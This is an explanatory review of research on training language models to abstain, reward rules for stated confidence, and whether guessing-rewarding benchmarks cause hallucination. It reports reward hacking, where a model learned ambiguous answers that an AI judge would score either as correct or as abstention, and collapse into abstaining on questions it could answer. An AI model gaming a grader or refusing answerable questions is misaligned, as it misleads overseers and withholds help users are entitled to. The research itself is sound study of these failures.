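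Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, applied the same method to a search agent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. When 20% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent abstained on 29% of the test questions, up from 0.5%, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 42.5%. Zhang and colleagues count this among the failures of simple methods, but wrong answers also fell, from about 52% to 28%. The agent lost five right answers per hundred questions and avoided 24 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for any *L* above about 0.2. Going from 20% to 30% unanswerable questions was much less worthwhile, because the agent lost 12 more right answers per hundred and avoided 11 more wrong ones.

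The stronger objection is that the effect is hard to predict. When the agent had first learned to search by imitating a larger model, the same 20% had almost no effect, and it abstained on 0.4% of questions. A fixed reward for abstaining worked worse. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. But when trained without the imitation stage, it abstained 99.9% of the time and got nothing right. Abstaining is easier to learn than answering correctly, which takes several successful searches.

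Zhang and colleagues' fix is to set the reward separately for each question. Abstaining earns more on questions that an earlier version of the agent usually got wrong, and the reward drops if the agent abstains too often. When training started from the agent that had learned by imitation, this method cut wrong answers from about 44% to 28%, while accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) discourages needless abstention by deducting a point when the model abstains on an answerable question. On an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing, which makes the abstention more useful to the person asking. But a wrong answer to an answerable question loses no points, so the reward trains the model to detect missing information while still encouraging it to guess when an answerable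 question is too hard.

Pan and colleagues tested how well abstention carries over to AbstentionBench. Their method raises the incentive to abstain on questions where most attempts fail. In a single training run, it beat the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets, barely more than half.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Che and colleagues explain more generally why penalties can go wrong. If a model answers nearly everything and loses points on average, each training step makes it less likely to answer. Because the model uses many of the same parameters for every question, it also becomes less likely to answer questions it would get right.

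Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but it does little once the model has almost stopped answering. If *r* is the probability of answering, the push from the reward and the penalty's pull back toward the original model are both proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 at *r* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *r* = 0.001. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number to zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

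Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy trivia questions, which it could mostly answer, and hard ones, which it mostly couldn't. On 500 separate easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model's probability of answering fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

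They also show that rescaling rewards within each group, a common practice, can cancel the chosen penalty. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, rescaling keeps only the sign of that answer's reward. A wrong answer then counts the same whether the penalty was one point or nine, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to one half.

The team built its training mixture to trigger the collapse and used only one family of small models, so the result is a warning about a possible failure. Leading developers can evidently avoid it, since Gemini 4 Argon abstains readily and still answers nearly half of AA-Omniscience correctly. Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, then applying the confidence threshold only once the model is in use. GopherCite's designers did much the same when they replaced low-scoring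 answers with "I don't know".

### Rewards for stated confidence

To train confidence reports, Damani and colleagues combine a point for a right answer with a Brier penalty. If the model states confidence *q*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, but with 10% confidence it scores −0.01. On average, an answer with probability *p* of being right, given with confidence *q*, scores *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This average is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence. If the rule gave no point for being right, the model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

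Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs in two thirds of the examples. With an ordinary reward, the model got 63% right, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same two scores, so ordinary training seems to have made the model report very high confidence in nearly every answer.

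With the new reward, accuracy was 62%, ECE fell to 0.03 and the Brier score fell to 0.21. This is a large improvement, but a model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the right average level of confidence rather than from telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. An ECE of 0.21 is still high. It would result, for example, if every answer had a stated confidence of 80% but only 59% were right. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

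Che and colleagues point out that the expected reward, *p*², is almost flat near zero, so it barely rises when the model improves on questions it nearly always gets wrong. They doubled the points for a right answer, which changes the expected reward to *p* + *p*² and removes the flat part. In their single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the model ended up answering 98% of the questions in the easier group, with 94% accuracy. They used a small added classifier to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they have not shown that it would state the same confidence in words.

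### Confidence in deployed chatbots

Chatbots usually express confidence through wording and caveats rather than percentages, which makes calibration hard to measure in ordinary use. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Without a caveat, a user in Scotland has no reason to check an answer that may be correct only in England. The charity also found some inconsistent answers. Researchers often treat disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of uncertainty, but users can't see that disagreement if they ask only once.

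According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models still often gave confident wrong answers. The report also found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, partly because they overlook signs of error.

Displaying a confidence level may help, but people interpret it differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Augenstein (2026) reports an experiment in which 5,151 people judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence indicators and sources changed their first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. In accompanying interviews and a survey, people interpreted the AI's confidence in different and ambiguous ways. A model could therefore state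 a perfectly calibrated 70% confidence and still mislead some users about how far to trust it.

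## Do tests that reward guessing cause hallucination?

Training can make a model abstain, yet many leading models still guess. The best-known explanation is that the tests used to rank them reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, proposed it in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

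The argument has three premises. First, pretraining produces a model that states falsehoods about facts it cannot infer. Second, most tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's score. Third, developers choose between models by those scores, so later training does not remove the guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove the first premise under stated assumptions and support the second with a short proof and a survey of benchmarks. Their evidence for the third is mostly the scores that companies publish.

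### Errors from pretraining

The proof links writing statements to sorting them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and divide them into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Then make up a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can serve as a sorter: label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

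error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate here is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements that it labels wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total probability of those same statements in the training text.

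A model can mislabel a statement in two ways. It can label an error as valid, which means it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes such errors at least twice as often as they appear there. It can also label a valid statement as invalid, which means it gives a statement from the training text a probability no higher than the 1/|E| cutoff. If δ is near zero, the model must give statements at or below the cutoff about as much total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

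Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. If δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is about how often a random date is wrong.

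If the model said "I don't know" instead, it would make no errors. But δ would be 1, because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never appears in this example's training text. The lower bound on the error rate would then be negative, so it would not exclude any error rate.

Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns how closely the model's output matches the training text, rather than how accurately the model states its confidence. A model that abstains on every unfamiliar birthday can have a large δ and still state its confidence accurately. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, when δ is large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cutoff would improve the model's predictions.

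For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem leads to a more concrete bound. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions. In the new version, *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that state a fact found in no other example, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question. With a probability of at least 99%,

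error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With δ at zero, the corrections lower that minimum by about one percentage point for a billion examples and about twelve for a million.

The share of facts that appear once in the training text matters because it estimates how often the next question will be about a fact the text never mentions, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can memorize the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a program that memorizes every fact it has seen and guesses the rest at random. Its error rate is about *s*, so no proof could raise the bound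 by much.

The bound also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains, that each fact has a single wording, and that the answers are random and independent. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or users ask a different mix of questions, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. Real facts often follow partial patterns, which would make guesses better than random.

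In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Small neural networks trained on made-up biographies showed the same trend.

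In one of those networks, repeating 5% of the training examples late in training worsened calibration and cut hallucinations by about 40%, as the theory would suggest. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The numbers varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns drew only qualitative conclusions. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the review was probably not independent of the theory.

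The theorem does not explain why language models invent references. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes, so *s* should be low for references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers hold that no model can avoid hallucination entirely. For example, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that tests which reward guessing add more. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their own result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to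 everything else. Vempala says in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

The counterexample is correct, but nobody would want that program as an assistant. The preprint cites proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. The counterexample fits these proofs because it misses nearly all of the valid range. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, restates the 2023 result that hallucination is unavoidable if the model is calibrated to its training text and enough facts are missing from that text. Post-training can break that condition, but the model then loses some answers that would have been right.

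A model also has to recognize when it should abstain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "he is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When the riddle was changed so that the mother dies, models still answered as if there were a twist and missed the obvious answer, that the surgeon is the father. A confidence threshold does little to prevent errors like this, where the model is confident because the question resembles one it has seen many times.

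### How benchmarks grade abstention

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than abstaining, even if the guess is a random birthday with a one in 365 chance of being right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a model gains by guessing even if it knows nothing about the subject, whereas on open questions it needs at least a little information to gain.

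Kalai and colleagues checked how common such grading is by looking at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader and a ten-point scale. An unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention could score below a hallucination there too.

The count slightly overstates the case, because several of the nine have little to do with stating facts. SWE-bench measures whether a model's software patches pass tests, and IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas. But the sample also includes GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, knowledge tests that companies often cite when they release a model. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, though its main score is plain accuracy.

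Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive. When a search finds nothing reliable, a model under this grading still does better to guess.

### Do developers follow the scores?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table shows their scores under different penalties for a wrong answer, in points per hundred questions.

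| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points for each wrong answer puts the other model ahead. At *L* = 1, both models score below zero, so a model that always abstained would beat them both.

This shows that ranking models by accuracy can put the wrong one first, but it fits poorly with the claim that accuracy scores guide developers. OpenAI released the newer model even though it scored slightly lower. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also abstains readily, and GPT-6 Astra gave far fewer wrong answers than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience. Companies evidently can act against the incentive to guess, at least when another test or their own policy gives them a reason.

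Kalai and colleagues show that companies advertise accuracy. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included several of the nine benchmarks, and the company presented SimpleQA accuracy as a headline result when it launched Gemini 3, although SimpleQA's designers wanted abstentions to count. But Kalai and colleagues don't show how laboratories choose between versions of a model internally, or that any laboratory rejected a more cautious version because its accuracy was lower. Without such evidence, the premise about developers is the weakest of the three.

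There is better evidence that rewards used in training affect guessing. Gao and colleagues' Llama model stopped abstaining when it was trained with the ordinary reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that abstention increased with a reward based on checking answers against retrieved documents. Before training, Qwen3-8B rarely abstained on a set of short factual questions, and 22% of its answers were right. Afterwards it abstained on 55% of the questions, and 40% of the answers it gave were right.

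These experiments changed the training reward, not a public leaderboard. The two have the same effect if laboratories train on the same kind of all-or-nothing grading that leaderboards use, but a new leaderboard would help only if laboratories also changed their rewards. Rewarding guesses does not necessarily increase the number of errors. Gao and colleagues' model made fewer errors after training because it also learned to answer more questions correctly, though abstaining would have prevented many of the remaining errors.

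### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is the *open rubric*, a test question that includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) An equivalent version gives 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error. They recommend adding such instructions to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of other tests still reward guessing.

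Stating the penalty for wrong answers also avoids an argument about which penalty is right. When the penalty is hidden, its size can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher, as with Argon and Fable 5.1. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, and the test measures how well it does this.

To try this out, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question, first without this check and then with it.

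| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score at *L* = 1, rule not stated | Score at *L* = 0, rule stated | Score at *L* = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

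For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per hundred questions, but it also reduced right answers by 10. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the check. With an open rubric, it improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

Two features of the experiment weaken the case for open rubrics in particular. At *L* = 1, the check improved all four scores even when the models weren't told the rule, so a hidden penalty would also encourage developers to adopt it. At *L* = 0, where the instructions are never to abstain, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of two answers, so the small gains in that column come from having a second attempt and aren't evidence about abstention.

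Comparing the models without the check shows the effect of stating the rule more clearly. Ordinary accuracy had penalized Claude Opus 4.5 for abstaining. When it was told to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, and its gap behind GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told about a one-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini gave about 6 more right answers per hundred questions when guessing, but also 56 more wrong ones, so it had evidently been abstaining where it had little chance of being right.

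The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A stated rule can expose this overconfidence, but the experiment involved no training, so it does not show whether training on open rubrics would correct it.

### From tests to ordinary use

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful only when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing the rest of the time. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore doesn't tell the products it tests about its scoring rule, which subtracts four points for each wrong answer and so sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. This measures how the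 products behave by default, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty. Tests with stated rules and tests with hidden ones seem to complement each other.

Grading answers as right, wrong or abstaining also gives models a new way to score higher than they should. Gao and colleagues found that when an AI judge sorted answers this way, the model they were training learned to give ambiguous ones. The judge could count such an answer as right if it contained the correct fact, and as an abstention if it didn't. They fixed this by using a text search to detect phrases such as "I don't know" before the judge saw the answer. The fix would be harder to apply to long replies, which can reasonably express confidence in one claim and doubt about the next.

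Users may reward guessing even if tests stop doing so. Someone who often gets "I don't know" may switch to a chatbot that always answers, especially if they don't check the answers. If developers then train on user ratings, or track which products people return to, they will still have an incentive to build models that guess. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly doubts that companies in a competitive market will adopt tests that draw attention to their products' flaws. The number of users who would leave would have to be measured, and it probably depends on the task.

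There is little sign so far that major benchmarks or laboratories have adopted open rubrics for their main scores. Penalties for errors are more common. Besides AA-Omniscience, Kalai and colleagues cite a net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. They suggest stating this rule in the prompts. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models with stated penalties, including one of 100 points for a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem, which sets the threshold for answering at 99% confidence. But in September 2026, a year after the preprint, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that none of the four benchmarks it examined gave any credit for abstaining.
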